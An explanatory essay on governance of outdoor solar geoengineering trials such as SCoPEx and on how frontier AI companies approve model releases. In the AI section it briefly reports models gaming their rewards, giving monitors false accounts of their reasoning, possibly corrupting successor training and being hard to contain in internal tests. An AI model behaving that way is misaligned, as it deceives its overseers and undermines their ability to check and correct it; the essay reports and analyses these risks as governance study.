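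David Keith and Frank Keutsch of Harvard University wanted to check the computer models behind such judgements. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* dates their Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to 2014. A balloon would lift instruments and two propellers to about 20 kilometres and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, probably calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone. The propellers' wake would mix the material into a plume about a kilometre long and 100 metres wide. The balloon would then move back through the plume at walking pace to measure how the particles clumped, scattered light and changed the air's chemistry. The team hoped to follow the plume for more than 24 hours.

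Sulphate, the best-studied material, destroys ozone and heats the stratosphere. Calcium carbonate might do less of both, but it does not occur naturally there, so nobody knew how it would react. Keutsch's laboratory warned that existing simulations might make solar geoengineering "look too good". The experiment could therefore have weakened the case for using solar geoengineering.

The planned release was minute compared with Pinatubo's, though the materials differ:

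15,000,000,000 kg ÷ 2 kg = 7.5 billion

If the team had used sulphate instead, it would have released less than an airliner does in one minute of flight.

Keith and Keutsch also tried to separate the experiment from any later use of the technology. They chose a balloon partly because a real cooling programme would probably use aircraft. The main researchers promised not to seek patents, and the Harvard programme that supported them refused anonymous gifts and most money from fossil fuels.

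In 2019, after researchers had spent several years designing the SCoPEx experiment, Harvard set up an outside committee to advise its vice provost for research on whether the experiment should go ahead. Talati (2024) writes in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* that Harvard had intended the committee for a flight inside the United States. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for part of its life, recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that it looked like an afterthought, and that some people accused Harvard of creating it merely to justify the project. Sikina Jinnah, a later co-chair, told UC Santa Cruz that the researchers had proposed their experiment in a "governance desert". With almost no precedents to follow, the committee wrote its own procedures for reviewing the project's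 safety, finances, legality, scientific merit and dealings with the public.

### The empty balloon

Before releasing any particles, the team needed to test its propellers, winch and radio links. It could not find an American operator able to launch in early summer 2021 and bring the equipment down on land, so it turned to the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which had a launch site near Kiruna, in the Arctic. The test balloon would carry no particles or equipment for releasing them. By the team's count, more than 300 balloons flew in the stratosphere in 2019.

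The researchers and the committee had planned to consult the public once the particle releases began, according to *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*. This made sense if consultation was meant to address physical danger, since an empty balloon poses hardly any. But Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia's Kola peninsula, many of whom herd reindeer. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (Oksanen, 2023) found that the Sámi heard about the flight from the Indigenous Environmental Network, a group that campaigns against geoengineering, not from Harvard.

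In February 2021 campaigners wrote to three Swedish ministers to object to a test "towards the development of geoengineering technology" (Geoengineering Monitor, *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight*, 2021). The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organizations across the region, then joined Swedish environmental groups in a letter to the Harvard committee. The council's summary of that letter, *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, warns of "catastrophic consequences" from the technology and says nobody had consulted the Sámi or Swedish society at large. The letter also raised concerns about termination shock and about governments using geoengineering as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

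At the end of March the committee advised Harvard to suspend equipment flights in Sweden until after a thorough public consultation. The research team agreed, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the launch.

The consultation never happened. Åsa Larsson Blind, the Saami Council's vice president, accepted that the first flight carried limited risks but opposed testing the technology anywhere. She turned down an invitation to meet because a dialogue "would be seen as a negotiation", in which a few adjustments would allow the tests to go ahead. According to Oksanen, Indigenous peoples have learned to refuse early because "consultation" has often meant hearing about a decision already made, and because a project is very hard to stop once a developer has spent money on it.

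The council, supported by more than 30 Indigenous organizations, then asked Harvard to abandon SCoPEx altogether. The researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. In March 2024, Shaw and Stock announced on Harvard's behalf in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Keutsch was giving up the experiment. He said it was time to focus on other research. The Sámi clearly helped to stop the Swedish flight, but the project ended three years later, and opposition was probably only one of several reasons.

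The committee's final report advised future researchers to start talking to the public as early as possible, include social scientists in the team, avoid guessing in advance what a community will worry about, and plan how they will respond to what they hear. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that standard or central rules, written before anyone proposes an experiment, would ease the tensions they had faced. One of SCoPEx's lead investigators said that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". This leads Bedsworth to fear that, without predictable rules, researchers will respond to protests by telling the public less.

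### Free, prior and informed consent

The Saami Council's complaint about consultation rests on the principle of free, prior and informed consent. Under this principle, an Indigenous people must be able to decide on a project on its land without pressure, before the project begins, and with a full account of what it involves. Cooper's *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment* traces the principle to the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and to Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization. Both have limited legal force in Sweden, because the declaration is not a treaty and Sweden has never ratified the convention.

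Cooper describes two ways to read the principle. It may require only consultation, which governments can reduce to handing out information, or it may give the people affected part of the decision. The difference mattered at Storheia in Norway, where a developer built a wind farm on Sámi reindeer pastures despite the herders' objections. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the licence violated the herders' rights, but the wind farm kept operating.

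Some geoengineering researchers have obtained consent. Australian scientists sprayed seawater near the Great Barrier Reef to test whether they could brighten clouds and so shade the coral. Oksanen says they first got the agreement of the Manduburra, the traditional owners of the area, who sent an observer. An experiment off Haida Gwaii in western Canada fertilized the ocean to make plankton grow. One of the islands' two Haida band councils approved it, but many Haida people felt the council had not spoken for them. A researcher who wants a community's consent therefore has to find out who can give it.

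The principle protects a people's control over its own territory, which gave the Sámi a strong claim to refuse the use of their homeland for a project they thought wrong. It less clearly gave them a special say over whether anyone, anywhere, should study stratospheric aerosols. The Saami Council pressed both claims. In 2024 it welcomed the end of SCoPEx mainly because the project might have led to a technology for manipulating the atmosphere.

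### The people nobody asked about the delay

Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling*, written the day after the committee's recommendation, argues against the suspension. If solar geoengineering can reduce the harm from climate change, then delaying safe research delays that benefit, or makes it more likely that a desperate country will use the technology without understanding it. The people the delay would harm live mostly in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, or are not yet born. By one index, Sweden is the fifth least climate-vulnerable country. Nobody asked the most vulnerable people whether they wanted the flight postponed, and the balloon put Swedes at no greater risk than anyone in southern Africa.

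The article also accuses some opponents of "trolling", by which it means calling for consultation when none could change their minds. The charge has some merit, since Larsson Blind said openly that no adjustment to the tests would satisfy the council. But people who believe a project is wrong can still reasonably object to not being consulted, and the council never hid its opposition to the technology.

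The argument about vulnerable countries is stronger, but it applies to Harvard as well. Nobody had asked people in Niger or Bangladesh whether they wanted the experiment, so their silence cannot count as support. And the Sámi did not decide for the whole world, since Harvard could have flown from another country. Refusing to host a balloon is like refusing to fund a virus experiment, in that others remain free to look elsewhere. The comparison weakens if every community refuses, because the research programme would then have nowhere to fly and people in hot, poor countries might lose something valuable.

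Larsson Blind thought that local talks about one flight could not settle whether the world should develop this technology. *Legal Planet* argues that when risks are global and distant, public engagement should be global and continuous, rather than a step in approving each experiment. Both positions imply that a community near a launch site is the wrong body to approve the programme. It is harder to say whether a whole population could ever give informed consent.

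### Asking first, asking late and not asking

A British trial called SPICE had already failed this way before SCoPEx. In 2011 its engineers planned to fly a tethered balloon a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose. They wanted to learn whether a much longer hose could one day deliver particles to the stratosphere. The research council that funded them postponed the flight to allow more discussion with the public. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such tests and a patent application by two people connected with the project. The water was harmless, but SPICE tested delivery equipment, so it was much more closely linked to later use of geoengineering than SCoPEx was.

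In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They were studying marine cloud brightening, which would make low clouds over the sea more reflective. City leaders learned of the work only around the time it began, and they ordered it stopped. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk, but in June the city council voted unanimously not to let the spraying resume. Bedsworth, who thinks the experiment was well designed, attributes the vote partly to the lack of a transparent and genuine process for involving the public.

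In 2025 the news service E&E News published records showing that the researchers behind the salt-spray test on the Hornet and their backers had discussed a later test over about 3,900 square miles of ocean. Residents who had suspected that the spraying was the start of something larger were right, although planning ahead is not sinister and the later test would have needed its own permissions.

In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American company, launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide from the Mexican state of Baja California without asking the government for permission. Mexico then announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering, and the company moved its launches to the United States, where a 1971 law requires people who modify the weather to report it but not to get approval. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its flights. Young (2026), in *Stardust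 has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, describes the company as still launching balloons and selling "Cooling Credits" to customers. The balloons release too little sulphur dioxide to cool the world noticeably, but Make Sunsets presents each launch as real cooling rather than as research.

Three Israeli physicists, two of whom had done nuclear physics for their government, founded Stardust Solutions in 2023. By September 2026 the company had raised $75 million, including a $60 million round led by Lowercarbon Capital, a climate investment firm. It is developing its own reflective particles, aircraft-based systems for spreading them and equipment for monitoring them, and wants to sell the technology to governments. It has hired lobbyists in Washington to seek regulation and contracts. Stardust says it is doing research and development, not deployment. When it announced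 the $60 million round, the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, warned that the company planned outdoor experiments from April 2026. Young's profile of the company, published five months after that date, mentions no outdoor release.

Britain is again using public money to fund research on outdoor geoengineering. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious science, has a £56.8 million programme, still running in September 2026, on whether cooling methods could ever be practical, safe and governable. In 2025 it named five projects that might include small outdoor experiments, but researchers must first publish an environmental assessment and consult local people. In one project, a team led by Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer who had worked on SPICE, planned to expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere inside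 a balloon's gondola and bring it all back. ARIA's conditions address much of the complaint about SCoPEx, because consultation comes before the experiment and a public body sets the terms.

These cases reward the wrong behaviour. Harvard published its plans, paid for an outside committee and followed its advice, but never released any material, while Make Sunsets launched balloons without asking anyone and is still doing so.

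### What the treaties and bans cover

A 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity is the closest thing to a worldwide rule. It calls on governments to ensure that no geoengineering "that may affect biodiversity" takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been properly considered. It exempts small studies in a "controlled setting" if researchers need specific data and have assessed the possible effects beforehand. The Keutsch Group argued that SCoPEx would comply because two kilograms of chalky dust could not affect biodiversity. That seems right, though it is debatable whether a plume drifting through the open stratosphere counts as a controlled setting.

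The parties reaffirmed the decision in 2024. *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), by ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, calls it a moratorium. Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, says more cautiously that it discourages large-scale use. Her wording is closer to the legal position, because the decision invites governments to act but does not bind them. The United States has never joined the convention. The parties have also accepted that existing international law is an "incomplete basis for global regulation" (quoted in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*).

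In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment that would prohibit marine geoengineering except for legitimate scientific research that has passed an assessment. According to *Marine geoengineering*, from the UN's shipping agency, IMO, the amendment will create a legally binding regime once it is in force. That requires acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and only a handful have accepted it. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* records another appeal to the rest to do so. The amendment so far lists only ocean fertilization. The parties have considered adding other techniques, including marine cloud brightening, but the amendment would not cover putting particles in the stratosphere.

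American states have gone further, with bans passed in Tennessee in 2024 and in Florida and Louisiana in 2025. These laws forbid releasing substances into the air within the state for the express purpose of affecting the weather, the temperature or the intensity of sunlight. In Florida a violation is a felony, with a fine of up to $100,000. Many supporters of the bills were worried about "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory that the trails behind ordinary aircraft are a secret spraying programme. Even so, elected legislators have a better claim to speak for their residents than a university committee does.

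The three kinds of rule treat small trials and large programmes very differently:

| Rule | Legal force | A release the size of SCoPEx | Cooling the whole planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity decision | None | Allowed if researchers meet the conditions | Discouraged until governments understand the risks |
| London Protocol amendment | None until enough countries accept it | Outside its scope | Outside its scope if the particles go into the stratosphere |
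| State bans | Binding within the state | Banned if the purpose is to affect sunlight or climate | Banned only from that state's territory |

The state bans depend on the purpose of a release, so a scientist who releases dust to measure it, in amounts too small to dim the sun, might argue that they do not apply. Make Sunsets could hardly make that argument, because it sells cooling. A state also cannot protect its residents from the larger risk, because particles sprayed over another country would spread around the world.

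### Permission for a step and permission for a programme

Supporters of small trials argue that a flight that harms nobody needs only the ordinary permissions for a flight, and that approving it does not approve any larger step, which would need broader permission. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, published in December 2026, applies this reasoning to products like Stardust's. Waxman, Yahav and colleagues (2026) point out that the world has not decided whether to reflect sunlight, and argue that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. One of them, Amyad Spector, is a founder of Stardust.

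The comparison with a patient works only if somebody can refuse the surgery. Harvard's committee could advise against a SCoPEx flight, but it had no say over what a government might later do with the published results. No body now has the power to refuse the use of stratospheric aerosols. People who object to the programme can therefore only oppose individual trials, even harmless ones. This makes the Saami Council's refusal reasonable, but it does not show that the balloon was dangerous or that the research was a mistake.

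Trials also differ in how much their backers stand to gain from the next step. The SCoPEx team had no patents to sell and might have found evidence against the technology. Stardust's investors will get little return unless a government buys the product. A regulator that assessed only physical risk would treat a gram released by Stardust the same as a gram of the same particle released by a university, even though Stardust would have a much stronger interest in going further.

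One way to deal with the difficulty is to seek approval for the whole research programme at once. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) sets out 45 research activities, chosen by working backwards from a decision on whether the world could ever use stratospheric aerosols responsibly or should rule them out. A government that funded such a plan could no longer pretend that each experiment stood alone. It could say in advance which results would end the work and who would check them. But a plan written by people who want the research done does not itself authorise it, and a decision to rule the method out would be hard to enforce on countries that had learned how to use it.

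Some critics think that harm begins long before deployment, because the prospect of a cheap way to cool the planet gives governments a reason to delay cutting emissions. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist quoted in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), says this worry kept the subject taboo for a long time. Hundreds of researchers have signed an agreement that calls for an end to public funding of the research. If the critics are right, allowing the first step already causes some of the harm, and refusing a later step would come too late to prevent it. The size of the effect is disputed, and emissions have stayed high for decades for other reasons. Still, a trial's sponsors cannot answer this objection by showing that the trial releases very little dust.

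In October 2026 more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberately intervening in the climate. They remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) warns that governance is lagging behind states and companies that increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage. A lone company or billionaire is unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature, according to research described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026). So governments would probably decide whether to move from trials to a programme, and any of them might act alone.

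## How frontier AI models are approved for release

Private companies decide for themselves whether to release frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A company first pretrains a model on an enormous amount of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. The finished model is a set of numbers called weights. The company can run it for its own staff only, offer it to chosen customers, sell access to the public, or publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy. It can switch off access that it sells, but it can't take back weights that others have downloaded.

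### Why a model might cause a catastrophe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rules of the company that makes the Claude models, covers three main dangers. One is that a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons. A model that explained each step and corrected mistakes might enable someone with an ordinary science degree to make a known weapon. A stronger model might replace the few hundred specialists whose help a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon with effects as bad as Covid-19 or worse.

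Another danger is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding it for passing tests, and it may learn to cheat. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more capable models are better at gaming their rewards, and that some have given their monitors a false account of their reasoning. AI companies already use models in their research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the training of its successor, or the evidence that staff use to judge whether the successor is safe.

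The policy also covers the automation of AI research. If models could do most of it themselves, progress might become so fast that the other dangers would arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

No natural experiment limits these risks in the way that cosmic rays limit the risk from colliders, so people fall back on personal judgement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 that the risk of human extinction from AI was above 10 per cent within a decade. He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). The two views are consistent if most of the danger comes from models that nobody has built yet. Taken at face value, 10 per cent gives:

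0.1 × 8,300,000,000 = 830,000,000 expected deaths

That probability is more than 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb. The comparison is rough, because Hubinger was describing what a whole industry might do over ten years, and his figure isn't based on a calculation like the one done for Trinity. Other experts would put the probability far lower. But he helps build these systems, and no company's release procedure includes a judgment about whether a risk of that size is acceptable.

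### How Anthropic decides

The policy that Anthropic listed as current on 2 December 2026 took effect on 8 July. Under this policy, staff specialists first test what the company's models can do and how they behave. They write up the results in a Risk Report, which describes the safeguards and assesses how much risk remains. These reports come out every three to six months rather than with each new model. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

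Colleagues then look for weak points in the draft. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, give final approval. They decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or release as a result.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in choosing the directors, receive the decision only after that. Under the policy they ordinarily have no vote on it, although the board of any company can overrule its chief executive. Both bodies must approve the Risk Report, however, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from competitors' models.

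Outside reviewers have a smaller role. The policy requires a full external review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has also removed so much from the public report that outsiders could not judge it. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but it may approve the report before then. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block the report or the model's release.

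GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, and says of the latter that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause seriously.

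The people bound by the policy can also change it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Some changes gave outsiders more power, such as one that gave the Trust the right to request a review. Another reduced the number of employees guaranteed a full copy of each Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

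Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to apply its safety recommendations would probably be for third parties to judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. No third party has that job, so Amodei and his colleague make that judgment for Anthropic.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set out its approval procedure in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Staff test whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, which explicitly includes accepting any remaining risk. A board committee can review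 that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar dangers and adds models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Testers try to give warning before a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. Once a model reaches that level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the danger to an acceptable level. A governance body within the company must accept that argument before general release. The framework does not name one person who signs off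 on the release, and it gives no outside trust a vote. The previous version, from February 2025, said that Google's adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

These differences matter less than they may seem to, because the people exposed to the risk did not choose the chief executive, the directors or the trustees, and cannot remove them. A director or trustee who doesn't work for a company may well be more cautious than its chief executive, however.

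### Thresholds without a tolerated risk

The three frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. A capability threshold requires the company to add certain safeguards or make a stronger case for safety if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. It doesn't specify how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. A risk acceptance criterion, which people in the AI industry usually call a risk tolerance, would set that limit.

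According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), organizations following established risk management usually decide at the planning stage what risk they will accept, then analyse the risk and compare the result with that criterion. The paper finds that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

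In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

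Stelling and her colleagues could not tell from most frameworks who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

These scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and a different team might have marked some answers differently. The benchmark also came partly from SaferAI's own earlier work. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, so its score of 34 per cent applies to a document it no longer uses. But the new policy has no numerical risk tolerance either. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety but doesn't specify how strong it should be.

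A company can reasonably defend leaving out the probability of catastrophe on the grounds that nobody knows how to calculate it. The dispute over altered flu viruses produced two estimates that differed by a factor of millions, and the chance that an AI model will deceive its makers is harder to estimate than the chance that a laboratory worker will catch flu. Any published figure might therefore be falsely precise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects more fundamentally to seeing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build it.

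Regulators set limits for bridges and nuclear waste sites so that everyone knows how safe is safe enough, even though engineers can make them safer. Amodei is right that the risk from AI isn't fixed either, but that doesn't rule out a limit. Stelling and her colleagues would accept a tolerance stated as a number or as a measurable condition in words. They mainly argue that a company with no stated tolerance still has one, which is whatever risk remains after the safeguards it happened to choose. Outsiders can't easily dispute an unstated limit or notice when the company loosens it.

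### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to a small group of organizations that run critical infrastructure. It also committed $100 million to help them repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

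Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a commentary from the same month, calls Anthropic's decision against a general release reasonable but the way it was made alarming. No regulator could have required that decision, and no government could have stopped a general release. The article argues that people had reason to feel relieved but were not protected, because the next company might choose to release a model with the same abilities.

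Anthropic's best-known decision to hold back a model seems to have come from executives' judgement rather than from a rule that an outsider could have used to predict it. The July version of the company's written policy lists thresholds for weapons, misalignment and automated research but none for cyberattacks, and its change log shows no cyber threshold being removed after April.

Anthropic did not need the world's permission to keep Mythos Preview from the public, just as a funder does not need it to turn down a virus experiment. But Anthropic also chose which organizations could protect themselves first, and a hospital or a small country's power company left off the list had no way to appeal. According to Just Security, unauthorized users reportedly gained access to the model within weeks.

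Not every flaw was fixed during the head start. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported the security firm VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to software maintainers.

That month the company also began selling a successor to the public. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Three weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is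 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Within eight months, Anthropic had itself decided to restrict one model, release another and pause general releases of new ones.

### What METR's reviews could establish

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covered its models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence might still support "very low". The company then sought an opinion from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

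Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's answer in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

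Agreement on those grounds is only limited reassurance. A reviewer who judges a model safe because its capabilities are limited, but finds its safeguards weak, may not reach the same judgement about a more capable model. Anthropic's models improve every few months, so a judgement that depended on the limits of the July models is weak evidence that their successors are safe.

The terms of the review limited it too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight", since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers would never have known about a review that the company vetoed.

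Anthropic gave METR much better access for its next review, sharing extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

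METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress crosses the full threshold for automated research if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. METR's estimate covers a narrower set of tasks, so it does not prove that Anthropic has crossed that threshold. But the thresholds are not far off. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, says the Financial Times reported in mid-November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

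An unfavourable review would not have forced Anthropic to do anything. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the section on automated research in the company's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, but the policy did not require Anthropic to withdraw a model or redo the analysis.

### Doubts inside the companies

In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills, who wrote the story, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more capable than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training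 new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly.

Anonymous sources have their own motives, and two dozen people may not be typical of companies with thousands of staff. Still, Anthropic's conduct supports part of the story. Six days later, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that six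 weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Employees and researchers have also been debating whether to stop releasing the strongest models and keep them for internal use. This would prevent outsiders from misusing the models unless someone stole the weights. It would reduce the risk from misalignment much less, because companies give their internal models access to their code, their computers and the training of successor models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

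Release is therefore only part of the decision. On 15 July 2026, the public could not use Anthropic's most capable model, which the Risk Report calls Model 2. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, but its policy gives it up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. In November it added an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

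Outsiders have seen little of this internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four companies took part voluntarily. Customers might give some permission by using a product, but nobody outside the company gives it for a model that they can't use and may never hear about.

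### What the law allows

American law gives officials more information about frontier models than it did in 2025, but still no general power to stop a release. Europe has gone further. The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Can anyone outside the company stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No. The state can fine a company afterwards |
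| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No. The state will be able to fine a company afterwards |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Yes, within the EU. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, for companies that sign it | No, but signing is a way to show compliance with the Act |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No |

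California's law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about serious incidents and their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and her colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

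This turns a company's promises into legal duties, which is an improvement. But the state enforces a standard that the company wrote, so a company can limit its legal duties by promising less. It can also amend its framework as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required safety evaluations and a means of shutting a model down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

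In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law as amended in March 2026 drops that ban and, like California's, relies on disclosure.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company if it refuses. These powers had not yet taken effect in April, when Just Security wrote that no government could have stopped a general release of Mythos. They are still weaker than a licensing requirement, because a company can launch a model without the Commission's approval and officials would normally step in afterwards. A Commission order covers the European market, so it could not prevent a release in the United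 States or recall weights that people had already copied. It is also poorly suited to a model that a Californian company doesn't release.

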